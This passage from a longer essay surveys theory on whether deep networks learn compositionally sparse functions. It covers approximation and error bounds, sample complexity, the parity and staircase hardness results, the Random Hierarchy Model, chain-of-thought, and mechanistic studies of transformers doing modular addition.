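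Showing that depth is necessary requires functions that a deep network can represent with few units but a shallow one provably cannot. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of the distance from the origin that a network with two hidden layers can represent with polynomially many units, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many. Matus Telgarsky found functions that oscillate so often that a network must be either deep or very large to represent them. Poggio and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it does not show a gap between deep and shallow networks, because its lower bound on the error of shallow networks shrinks exponentially as units are added, while its upper bound on the error of deep networks shrinks only polynomially.

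### Errors that pass through the layers

Each node's subnetwork has a small error, which it passes on to the next node. Suppose every subnetwork is within ε of its constituent function, and each constituent function magnifies a change in its inputs by a factor of at most K. The error is at most ε after one layer and at most ε + Kε after two, because the second node adds its own error to the magnified error of the first. After L layers it is at most ε(1 + K + … + K^(L−1)). If K is at least 1, this is no more than L·K^(L−1)·ε, the bound Poggio gives in the October 2025 paper.

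The tree over eight inputs has three layers. With K = 1, as when each node returns the larger of two numbers, the errors can add up to 3ε. The 700 units therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.3. To guarantee 0.1, each node must be accurate to about 0.033, which takes about 6,300 units in total. With K = 2, the sum is 7ε and the simpler bound is 12ε. In a tree over 1,024 inputs, which has ten layers, K = 2 gives a sum of 1,023ε. This is still manageable because the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of d, so the magnification is polynomial in d.

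In a chain, the error bound is exponential in the number of steps. A chain over 1,024 inputs has 1,023 steps, so with K = 2 the bound is about 10³⁰⁸ε. This chain still meets the definition of compositional sparsity. The theorem avoids this problem because its smoothness condition limits the derivatives enough to keep K at or below 1. Functions of bits also avoid it, because a small subnetwork can compute a logic gate exactly, which leaves no error to magnify.

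Smoothness therefore affects both how large a subnetwork each node needs and how much its errors grow as they pass through later nodes. Interleaving digits fails on both counts. It requires large subnetworks, and even a tiny upstream error corrupts the far decimal places that the final node depends on. An upstream error can also push a node's input to an unusual value, so each subnetwork has to be accurate everywhere, not just on average. Poggio and colleagues therefore measure the largest error over all inputs.

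### From parameters to training examples

A network that needs few parameters might still need far too many examples. Statisticians study this problem in regression, where they estimate a function from n noisy examples. For functions of d inputs with smoothness m, the best possible worst-case squared error shrinks like n^(−2m/(2m+d)). With m = 1 and eight inputs, this is n^(−0.2), so reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many examples. With 1,000 inputs, the same reduction takes 10⁵⁰¹ times as many.

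Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler (2019) and Johannes Schmidt-Hieber (2020) proved that deep networks can do much better when the target function is a composition. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) summarise the error rate from this line of work as roughly n^(−2m/(2m+k)), where n is the number of examples, and k and m are the arity and smoothness of the most difficult constituent function. For k = 2 and m = 1, the rate is n^(−0.5), so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples, regardless of the number of inputs.

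A node's effective smoothness also depends on the nodes that come after it. A square root turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into 0.01, so it counts as having smoothness one half, and it halves the effective smoothness of every node that feeds it. A two-input node with m = 1 followed by three square roots has an effective smoothness of one eighth. The rate then drops to n^(−1/9), even if later nodes are very smooth, so a tenfold reduction in error takes a billion times as many examples.

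These results are closer to practice than the approximation theorem in one respect, because the network's layout need not follow the function graph. Kohler and Sophie Langer obtained such rates for fully connected networks in 2021. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that the rate depends on the largest number of inputs to any constituent function, and that nobody has to select the relevant variables beforehand. But the proofs assume that somebody has already found the network that best fits the examples among all networks of a chosen size.

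### Networks with more parameters than data

The optimal network size in the parameter-counting proofs is also much smaller than that of modern networks. More parameters allow a closer fit to the target function but also to the noise, and the best compromise has fewer parameters than examples. For arity two and m = 1, the best number of parameters is around √n, or about a thousand for a million examples. Engineers routinely train networks with more parameters than examples, and the proofs give no useful guarantee for these networks.

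Huang and colleagues therefore measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights, with an adjustment for the thresholds, and then multiply the results for all layers. In one example from their proof, they approximate x² between 0 and 1 by adding up j ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit starts to respond at a different point and has an output weight of 2/j. Ten units give an error of at most 0.005, and a thousand give at most 0.0000005, yet the product of the layer results never exceeds 3. Because the total output weight stays the same, adding units improves accuracy without making the network more able to fit noise.

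Huang and colleagues limit this product and prove error bounds for compositionally sparse functions. The bounds hold for networks of any width above a minimum. For a binary tree, the exponent depends on d only through log d, and the remaining factors are polynomial in d. In principle, the bounds extend the theory to networks with more parameters than data points.

The rates are very slow. For a tree over eight inputs with m = 1, Huang and colleagues' formula gives n^(−1/20), so a tenfold reduction in error takes 10²⁰ times as many examples, compared with 100,000 times as many without any knowledge of the tree. Their exponent becomes better than the exponent for methods that ignore the tree only somewhere between 64 and 128 inputs. At 1,024 inputs, it is 1/62 against 1/513. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be the best possible, and that they concern the best-fitting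 network under the limit, which ordinary training does not impose explicitly. The result shows that surplus parameters need not bring back the exponential dependence on d, but it does not explain how well large networks perform in practice.

They describe their guarantee as the first of its kind for compositionally sparse functions. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, had already proved a related norm-based bound that adapts to large widths. It covers targets such as h(g(x)), where g is smooth and reduces the number of dimensions, so h can be fairly rough and still be learnable. In their experiments, the rate of improvement with more data changed abruptly depending on whether g or h was harder to learn, as their theory predicted.

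### Two other ways round the curse

Structure in the inputs is one alternative to compositional sparsity that could make these tasks feasible. Photographs of one rigid object under fixed lighting vary only with the camera's position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe. They therefore lie on a six-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. A network has to be accurate only in the grid cells that this surface passes through. With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are about 10⁶ of these cells, whether the images have a thousand pixels or a million.

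This explanation doesn't require the target function to decompose into parts. It works for any smooth function of the six numbers, even one that mixes them without any structure. Danhofer and colleagues object that real data may lack the regular geometry of textbook manifolds, and that no known practical method reliably recovers the right coordinates from complicated data. The dimension also has to be quite small. If it were 40, the same estimate would give 10⁴⁰ cells, and the function would also need to be quite smooth.

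The other alternative is the multi-index model, f(x) = g(Ax), in which the matrix A turns the d inputs into r weighted sums, with r much smaller than d. A medical risk score might depend on a thousand measurements only through two such sums. The network then needs 2,000 weights to compute the sums and about 100 units for g. This model meets the formal definition of compositional sparsity if each sum is split into additions of two numbers. Huang and colleagues say it is not sparse compositional because each weighted sum in their graph takes all d inputs. The model is an alternative only to the stronger claim about natural tasks, since it has no hierarchy of meaningful parts.

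Compositional structure and low-dimensional data can also be combined as explanations. Nagler and Langer argue that the two do not compete, and they prove a theorem in which each constituent function is smooth and takes inputs from a low-dimensional set. They cite Alessio Ansuini and colleagues (2019), who found that hidden-layer activations in trained networks typically lie near such sets.

### What the success of deep learning is evidence for

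The explanations lead to different expectations about a network's internals. If compositional sparsity is responsible and the network follows the function graph, the network should contain intermediate values that each depend on a few earlier ones, and removing most connections should do little harm. If the data lie on a manifold, the early layers might compute coordinates such as the camera's position, and the later layers might compute some general function of all of them. The coordinates need not be ones a person would choose, because any smooth remixing of the six numbers describes the same surface. The later layers might even resemble a lookup table. In the network that Nagler and Langer construct for their proof, one part finds the grid cell containing the input, another retrieves that cell's stored coefficients, and a third uses them to evaluate a polynomial.

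A multi-index model would show up as a first layer that responds to only a few directions in the input, followed by a dense function of the resulting numbers. The first layer's weight matrix would therefore have low rank. But Poggio and colleagues also predict low-rank matrices from their compositional theory, so finding them would not distinguish between the two accounts.

The success of deep networks in high dimensions is consistent with all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Comparisons between methods are more informative. Samory Kpotufe showed in 2011 that nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the answers for the most similar examples, also adapts to low-dimensional data. If low dimension fully explained the success of deep networks, nearest-neighbour regression on raw pixels should work about as well, but it does far worse on photographs. Low dimension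 also doesn't explain why small patches help on CIFAR-10, and neither does a small number of relevant weighted sums, because neither property depends on which pixels are neighbours. The benefit of depth is harder to interpret, because extra layers could help with training as well as representation.

For vision, then, there is reasonable evidence that some kind of composition matters, but it is weaker evidence for low arity. In Nagler and Langer's theorem, the difficulty of representing a constituent function depends on how many ways its inputs can vary together. A function with a thousand inputs that always lie near a three-dimensional surface is about as hard to represent as one with three inputs. A network could be built entirely from such functions and avoid the curse of dimensionality, even though a researcher tracing the connections into any one of them would find a thousand inputs.

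### From a possible network to a trained one

The approximation theorem proves that a network mirroring the function graph exists. Poggio and colleagues tested the theorem on functions of four inputs by comparing shallow networks with tree-shaped networks that had the same number of parameters. They gave both 60,000 examples and ran 200 searches over training settings to get the best result from each. They report that the results support the theory. But they had wired the tree into the network before training, so the experiment could not show whether training would find it.

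Poggio and colleagues note that the network's graph only needs to contain the function's graph, not match it exactly, although the extra connections add parameters. This makes the theorem more relevant to ordinary networks, since a sufficiently large fully connected network contains many different graphs. It also weakens any inference from the theorem about how a network works internally.

No network of realistic size can store a separate answer for every cell of a grid over 1,000 inputs, so a network that was accurate in every cell would have to exploit some regularity in the target function. In practice, researchers test accuracy on examples that resemble the training data, which is a much weaker requirement. A network could pass such a test with the same error whether its computation followed the tournament, the chain, a combination of pieces from several graphs, or none of them.

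## Whether training finds the parts

Premise 3 is about ordinary training, in which nobody wires the function graph into the network beforehand or supplies the best-fitting weights.

Finding the best fit can be intractable even for tiny networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples. This means no efficient method can work in every case unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently.

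### Small circuits that no algorithm can learn

A more general obstacle comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptographers believe such functions exist. If they do, there are families of small Boolean circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Danhofer and colleagues take this result from a 1986 paper by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali.

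The argument uses pseudorandom functions. A secret key of, say, 128 bits selects one function from a family of 2¹²⁸. Each function has a small Boolean circuit, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm could study a moderate number of examples and then predict new outputs noticeably better than chance. Anyone could then use it to distinguish the function from coin tosses, which it could not predict better than chance. So no such algorithm exists, whether it uses gradient descent or another method, and whether it stores what it has learned as a network, a program or a table.

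These functions are all compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity does not imply learnability. Danhofer and colleagues accept this and say that learning needs further structure in the task or more information than inputs and outputs. The theorem does not establish how hard typical tasks are, since the labels in a typical task, such as classifying photographs, are not generated by a cipher. Much recent theory therefore studies typical cases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a preference for accurate average-case predictions over worst-case bounds as common in the work they survey.

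### Parity gives no partial credit

Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily. Suppose the target is the parity of ten bits out of a hundred, and the learner has to discover which ten from about 17 trillion possible subsets. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has found nine of the ten bits and computes their parity does no better than guessing.

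This is a serious problem for gradient descent, which needs some sign that each small step goes in the right direction. The gradient is an average over examples, and for parity the contributions of different examples almost cancel. The difficulty depends on the learning method, since Gaussian elimination solves the same task easily. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than a hundred random examples are usually enough to solve for the subset.

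### Staircases

Some functions contain a parity and are still easy for gradient descent. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three bits, which are hidden among d input bits. With each bit coded as +1 or −1, parity is simply a product:

g = x₁x₂x₃

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Linear methods, which fit weights to a list of features fixed in advance, need on the order of d³ examples to learn either f or g. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn f from a number of examples proportional to d, but it cannot learn g from so few.

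We can see why by multiplying each function by a single input and averaging over all possible input values. For f, multiplying by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, because x₁ times itself is 1. The terms x₂ and x₂x₃ average to zero, which leaves 1. The same calculation with any other input gives 0, so training increases the weights on x₁. Once a neuron responds to x₁, the gradient also reflects the average of x₁x₂f, which is 1 as well, so training next increases the weights on x₂, and then on x₃. For g, every single input and every pair of inputs gives an average of 0. Only the full triple gives 1, and it is one of 161,700 possible triples among a hundred inputs.

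In practice, g gives a faint signal because a network's small random starting weights make each neuron respond slightly to every combination of inputs. For a product of k variables among d inputs, the signal on a relevant input is on the order of d^(−(k−1)/2), or about 0.01 when k = 3 and d = 100. Distinguishing an average of 0.01 from random fluctuations takes roughly 10,000 examples.

Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each adds at most one new variable. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, since the first four terms introduce all the variables, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, since x₃x₄ adds two variables at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient except for rare, finely balanced choices of the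 coefficients. The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks whose weights move a long way during training.

The function g = x₁x₂x₃ is harder to learn than f, even though its function graph is smaller. Computing g takes two multiplications, while computing f = x₁(1 + x₂(1 + x₃)) takes two multiplications and two additions. Computing g step by step gives x₁, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃, and f is the sum of these three values. The output of f therefore gives some information about each step, while the output of g gives only the last value.

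### The leap of a function

A year later, the same authors extended this idea to functions whose terms add several variables at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as follows. Order its terms in any way, and note the largest number of new variables that a single term adds. The leap is the smallest value of this number over all possible orderings. Functions with the merged-staircase property have leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. (When the inputs are real numbers with a bell-curve distribution, a similar definition also counts the power to which each new variable appears.)

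They conjecture that, up to logarithmic factors, stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Here each step estimates the gradient from one new example, so the number of steps is also the number of examples. With a hundred inputs, the product of six variables has leap 6 and would take about 10¹⁰ steps, ignoring constants. Adding the term x₁x₂x₃ to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the estimate to 10⁴. With the full staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, the leap is 1 and the estimate falls to about 100. Linear methods need around 10¹² examples for each of the three targets, because the number they need depends on how many variables the largest term has.

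Abbe and colleagues illustrated the pattern by training a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs on the sum of the first variable and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen variables. The error fell each time the network found another term and stayed almost constant for long periods in between. They saw similar plateaus in five-layer networks.

The proof is much narrower than the conjecture, which covers nearly all functions of a fixed number of relevant variables and fully connected networks of any fixed depth, trained in the ordinary way. The proof covers only two-layer networks and independent bell-curve inputs. Its target functions are sums of nested products in which each term adds at least two new variables, or one variable at a higher power. It also changes the training procedure by training the first layer before the second, keeping the neurons' thresholds fixed and preventing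 the first-layer weights from growing too large. For functions of bits, the paper also proves that any method that receives only noisy averages of the data needs resources on the order of d^leap. This suggests that gradient descent cannot do much better, but does not prove it, because stochastic gradient descent works from individual examples.

The analysis assumes that training uses a new example at every step, but engineers usually go through the same data several times, at least outside language modelling. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing data would lower the number of examples needed to about d^(leap/2). Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Luca Arnaboldi and colleagues, which showed that reuse can completely change how quickly a network learns whole classes of functions. The analysis also assumes that the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph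 are strongly related, and the leap has no agreed definition for such data.

### Finding the relevant inputs

In these results, much of the training time goes into finding the support, the set of inputs that the target function depends on. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support Is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD* (2024), Pierfrancesco Beneventano, Andrea Pinto and Tomaso Poggio found that stochastic gradient descent with small batches shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs towards zero, even though the training objective doesn't penalize those weights. Gradient descent on the whole dataset at once also fitted the target, but it needed an explicit penalty on the weights to remove the irrelevant inputs.

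This is encouraging for interpretability because training can remove connections that are unnecessary for the task. But the result concerns only the input layer, and premise 3 also requires the constituent functions in later layers. In image recognition, almost every pixel matters for some photograph, so we would learn very little from knowing the support.

Even when the support is small, learning the function on it may be harder than finding it. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a function that sums its P relevant variables with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, then adds the product of some of them. The leap is 1 because the weighted sum introduces every variable separately. Gradient descent can therefore find the relevant inputs quickly, but it still has to learn the product, which may be a large parity. The theory treats P as fixed while d grows, so the computation needed to learn the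 parity counts as a constant, but that constant could be enormous if P were fifty.

In *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), Yatin Dandi and colleagues study networks that reduce the number of relevant directions in several stages, using bell-curve inputs and targets that depend on a hierarchy of smaller and smaller sets of directions. They prove that gradient descent can turn one high-dimensional problem into a series of lower-dimensional ones, so that a deep network needs far fewer examples than a shallow one. This is closer to premise 3 than support recovery is, because later layers build on what earlier layers have learned. The proof again relies on a controlled form of training, in which the layers are trained in turn. Danhofer and colleagues complain more generally that such work usually deals with two-layer networks or heavily restricted three-layer ones, and with training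 procedures that engineers seldom use.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) invented the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks with a known function graph, and trained ordinary deep networks on these tasks.

The data come from a simple grammar. In a version with eight classes and three levels, every symbol can expand into any of eight pairs of symbols. The computer draws these rules at random before generating any data, with the restriction that no pair can stand for two different symbols. To generate an example of class 5, the computer picks one of the eight pairs for that class. It then replaces each symbol in the pair with one of that symbol's eight pairs, which gives four symbols, and does so once more to get eight. The network receives these eight symbols and has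 to name the class. Cagnetta and colleagues call pairs that stand for the same symbol synonyms.

Computed from the bottom up, the target function has the same graph as the tournament for the largest of eight numbers, with seven constituent functions that each take two inputs. Each constituent function looks up a pair of symbols and returns the symbol that the pair stands for. The functions on each level share the same rules, so three tables of 64 rows each describe the whole target function.

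With n classes, m synonyms per symbol and L levels, Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

P* ≈ n · m^L

training examples. They counted a task as learned when the error on new examples was below a tenth of the error from guessing. In the version above, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. With a fourth level there would be sixteen input symbols and about 280 trillion sequences, but the estimate rises only to 32,768 examples. Two-layer networks, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on inputs of four symbols, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible sequences. Deep networks also failed to escape the exponential growth when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a way that barely changed their internal features.

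The formula can be explained by counting. Because the rules are random, some pairs are more common in one class than in another at a given position. Synonyms have the same frequencies in every class, since they stand for the same symbol and the computer picks among them evenly. A learner can recognise synonyms by counting once it has enough examples for the counts to be reliable. With 4,096 examples, there are 512 per class, and each of the 64 possible pairs appears at a given position in about eight of them. Random sampling changes a count of eight by around 35%. The true frequencies of different pairs also vary by around 35%, so real differences become visible at roughly this number of examples.

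Cagnetta and colleagues then replaced pairs in the input with synonyms and measured how much the hidden-layer activations changed, relative to how much they differ between two unrelated inputs. In trained networks, replacing pairs at the lowest level had almost no effect from the second layer onwards, replacing synonyms one level up had almost none from the third layer onwards, and so on. These layers evidently represented pairs that stand for the same symbol almost identically, as one would expect if the network computes the constituent functions one level at a time. This insensitivity to synonyms appeared at the same number of training examples as the drop in error.

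Some of this structure was built in, because the measurements come from convolutional networks whose depth and layout matched the tree. Fully connected networks with enough layers needed similar numbers of examples, so learning the task does not depend on the matching layout. The proof covers only one step of gradient descent in a two-layer network that receives a single pair, and the evidence for the higher levels is experimental.

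In the most informative experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations by choosing rules that made every pair equally common in every class, at every position and level. They kept the function graph, the arity and the network the same. The networks performed little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible sequences. The simplest version of this task, which uses two symbols, is parity.

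This agrees with the results on staircases, although the two theories use different data and mathematics. In both, gradient descent finds a part when that part alone gives some information about the answer. Neither compositional sparsity nor a network with the right layout is enough without this partial information. It seems reasonable to assume that the parts of natural tasks provide it, because a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely even if the rest of the photograph is hidden, but premise 1 does not include this assumption.

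Cagnetta and colleagues also apply their formula to CIFAR-10. Assuming ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, it predicts that a network needs between 1,250 and about 34,000 training examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. This is at best a check on the order of magnitude, because the range is wide and nobody has measured the number of synonyms or levels in photographs. Their model of the data also leaves out ambiguity, errors and trees of varying shape, which are all common in images and language.

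### From classes to language

*Towards a Theory of How the Structure of Language Is Acquired by Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart, adapted the Random Hierarchy Model from classification to next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. The network receives all but the last symbol of a sequence and has to predict the last one. With few training examples, it uses only the symbols closest to the end, which belong to the smallest branch of the tree containing the last symbol. With more examples, it learns the rules of larger branches, one level at a time. If every rule expands a symbol into two, the network's predictions successively match the best possible predictions from the statistics of groups of two, four and eight symbols.

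The steps arise because distant symbols correlate more weakly with the last one, so detecting these correlations takes more examples. In classification, by contrast, the networks learned all the levels at about the same number of examples.

The frequency of real words also roughly follows Zipf's law, falling as a power of a word's rank. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives the grammar's rules power-law frequencies. For next-token prediction, the long-run rate of improvement depends on the hierarchy and not on how unequal the frequencies are. The architecture may also matter. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares transformers with convolutional networks on such artificial languages. All of these languages have a known tree, unlike natural text.

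### Showing the intermediate steps

Learning becomes far easier when the examples include intermediate results. For example, a chain of nineteen two-input gates can compute the parity of twenty bits. If each training example also lists the output of every gate, the learner can treat each gate as a separate small problem. For the last gate, there are 38 earlier values (twenty bits and eighteen gate outputs), which make 703 pairs. Each pair has 16 possible functions, so there are 11,248 candidate rules. Any wrong rule gives the wrong result on at least a quarter of random inputs, so sixty examples will almost certainly rule out every wrong candidate for all nineteen gates.

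Much the same search works for other circuits made of two-input gates, even circuits that compute pseudorandom functions. The hardness theorem still holds because it assumes the learner sees only inputs and final outputs. Similarly, an attacker who could read a cipher's intermediate values could work out its key.

Eran Malach turned this idea into a general theorem in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* (2023). For any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which a very simple next-token predictor can learn to compute it. The predictor can even be linear, choosing each token using only weighted sums of earlier ones. A single weighted sum cannot compute the parity of two bits, but it can if the dataset includes intermediate tokens for whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are. Danhofer and colleagues derive from their own theorem the equivalent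 statement that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training sets for each constituent function in one of its decompositions.

Both statements assume that somebody has already decomposed the function. The dataset in Malach's theorem comes from running a program that computes the function, so whoever prepares the dataset must have that program. The theorem explains why good training data can make up for a weak architecture, but it is not evidence that gradient descent finds the parts when the data doesn't show them.

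Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, works in this way. Each new token can depend on everything written so far. They propose that the written steps divide a problem too hard to learn in one step into subproblems that each depend on a few earlier tokens. Poggio and Fraser had argued that a dataset with such steps should be enough to learn any compositionally sparse function whose constituent functions are learnable. Ordinary training text may partly serve as such a dataset, since textbooks and worked solutions contain many intermediate steps. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) also studies the benefits of reasoning in a hierarchical model of language.

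The conjecture is plausible, and it fits the experiment that a reader of Furman's essay recalled, in which intermediate answers let a network combine twenty questions instead of four. But the supporting argument is only a sketch. Danhofer and colleagues describe the model as a decision tree that sorts inputs into groups and applies a simple function to each group. They note that any function can be divided this way, so the division alone explains nothing. An explanation must also show that the groups are few and the functions simple. They leave open how a model represents, selects and learns these functions. Published text also omits many steps, especially those that writers found obvious or did not notice taking.

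A network's layout can also guide training. Danhofer and colleagues point out that swapping two hidden neurons in a fully connected layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so such a network has a huge number of equivalent solutions. Restricting which neurons can connect removes many of these solutions and may make training easier. But as with intermediate steps, whoever chooses the restrictions supplies part of the decomposition.

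### Learning a compositional function and learning it compositionally

A network that gives the right outputs has learned a compositional function, but it has learned the function compositionally only if its own computation contains the parts. Most of the theorems about training prove only that the outputs are right, so they don't establish premise 3, which also requires the parts.

The staircase results show that a network can learn a function in steps without ending up with a separate part for each step. During training, a two-layer network finds x₁, then x₂, then x₃, as if it were building a program from small pieces. But the finished network has only one hidden layer, so it cannot compute x₁x₂ in one layer and multiply the result by x₃ in the next. In the 2023 proof, the neurons that pick up the support end up with weights of nearly equal size on all the relevant inputs, and the output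 is a weighted sum over many such neurons. The weights therefore show which inputs matter, but no single neuron has to represent x₁x₂.

Deeper networks could in principle compute the products one after another. Abbe and colleagues found that a two-layer network quickly identified the three relevant inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but then struggled to fit the function, while a five-layer network reached a better fit faster. A two-layer network can easily represent this function, so the deeper network's advantage must have come from training. Abbe and colleagues do not settle why. The deeper network may have reused x₁x₂ to compute x₁x₂x₃, but we cannot tell from its lower error whether it did.

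The Random Hierarchy Model provides better evidence, because Cagnetta and colleagues looked inside the networks and found layers that treat synonyms alike. This shows which distinctions a layer has dropped, but not how it stores the ones it keeps. A symbol could occupy one neuron, a direction across many neurons, or a pattern mixed up with the symbols at other positions. The tree was also the only sensible decomposition of the task, and the convolutional layout favoured it. The result therefore gives no reason to expect the tournament over the chain, or the chain over the tournament, for the largest of eight numbers, where both are equally good.

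With chain-of-thought, the decomposition may be in the text and not in the network. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "the capital of Texas is Austin", the reader can see two steps. But the whole network runs once for every token, and each run could use small parts or something close to a lookup table. Training on written steps makes the function easier to learn partly because each run has less to do, which also reduces the pressure to develop a hierarchy inside a single run.

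## What small trained networks contain

Researchers have looked for the parts themselves in small networks trained on tasks that the researchers fully understand. They can work out in advance the ways a task could be done, then check which of these, if any, the network learned.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is the network behind Furman's clock-face example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network had one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, and one feed-forward layer with 512 neurons.

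The network uses trigonometry to add the two numbers, where a programmer would add them directly and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. It first places each number on a circle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores that point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn, so 100 sits 44/113 of the way round and 50 sits 22/113.

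Next, the network adds the two angles. It has only their coordinates, so it multiplies these according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, this gives the point 66/113 of the way round, which is where 37 sits.

The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Computing these scores takes only weighted sums, because the sine and cosine of wc do not depend on the input and can be stored in the output weights.

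One circle would leave very little margin for error. On the circle with k = 14, the number 45 sits right next to 37 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles (frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which arranges the numbers differently. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and no other number scores more than 2.6.

### Replacing and removing the parts

The first evidence for this algorithm was regular waves in the weights and activations. Ablations provide stronger evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of a network and measure how its loss changes. Loss is the measure of error that training is designed to reduce.

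Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. The output depended on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing any other frequency did not harm it.

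These results cover the network's internals as well as its outputs, and are about as good as evidence for an internal decomposition gets. The loss fell when Nanda and colleagues discarded everything outside the ten directions, so the rest was apparently noise or left over from earlier in training. However, the formula fitted the remaining 79 neurons less well, and analyzing this one very small network took a lot of manual work.

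The network first memorised its training examples, within about 1,400 passes through the data, and for thousands of passes after that it did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its performance on those pairs then improved quite suddenly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They showed that the trigonometric method had been growing steadily since shortly after the memorisation. Test performance jumped only once the method was complete and the network was losing the memorised answers.

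Without weight decay (a constant pressure on weights to shrink) or a similar constraint, this did not happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. They correctly predicted that networks could also go back from generalising to memorising. If their account is right, gradient descent favours whatever method fits the data with small weights, whether or not it has parts, and in this task that method happens to have them.

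The result is less closely tied to compositional sparsity than it may seem. Addition modulo 113 has only two inputs, so it is already a single function of arity two, and the theory gives no reason to divide it further. A researcher also would not have known to look for sines and cosines from the task's obvious function graph, which has an addition, a comparison and a subtraction.

### A second algorithm for the same task

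Small changes to a network can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. In others, the researchers had fixed the attention, so the network could not adjust how much each number counted. These networks also placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently, using a method the researchers call the Pizza.

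The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. Seen from the centre, this midpoint lies at half the angle of a + b, or in the opposite direction. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, and the network can approximate this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The Clock algorithm instead requires multiplying the two inputs, which is easier with working attention.

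Unlike the Clock, the Pizza becomes less certain the closer two numbers are to opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, the scores for correct answers did depend on the difference between the two numbers. When they kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A single circle gave an accuracy of only 32.8%, so this network needed several circles to make up for the pairs that each one handled badly. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how such networks train, also reports the Pizza.

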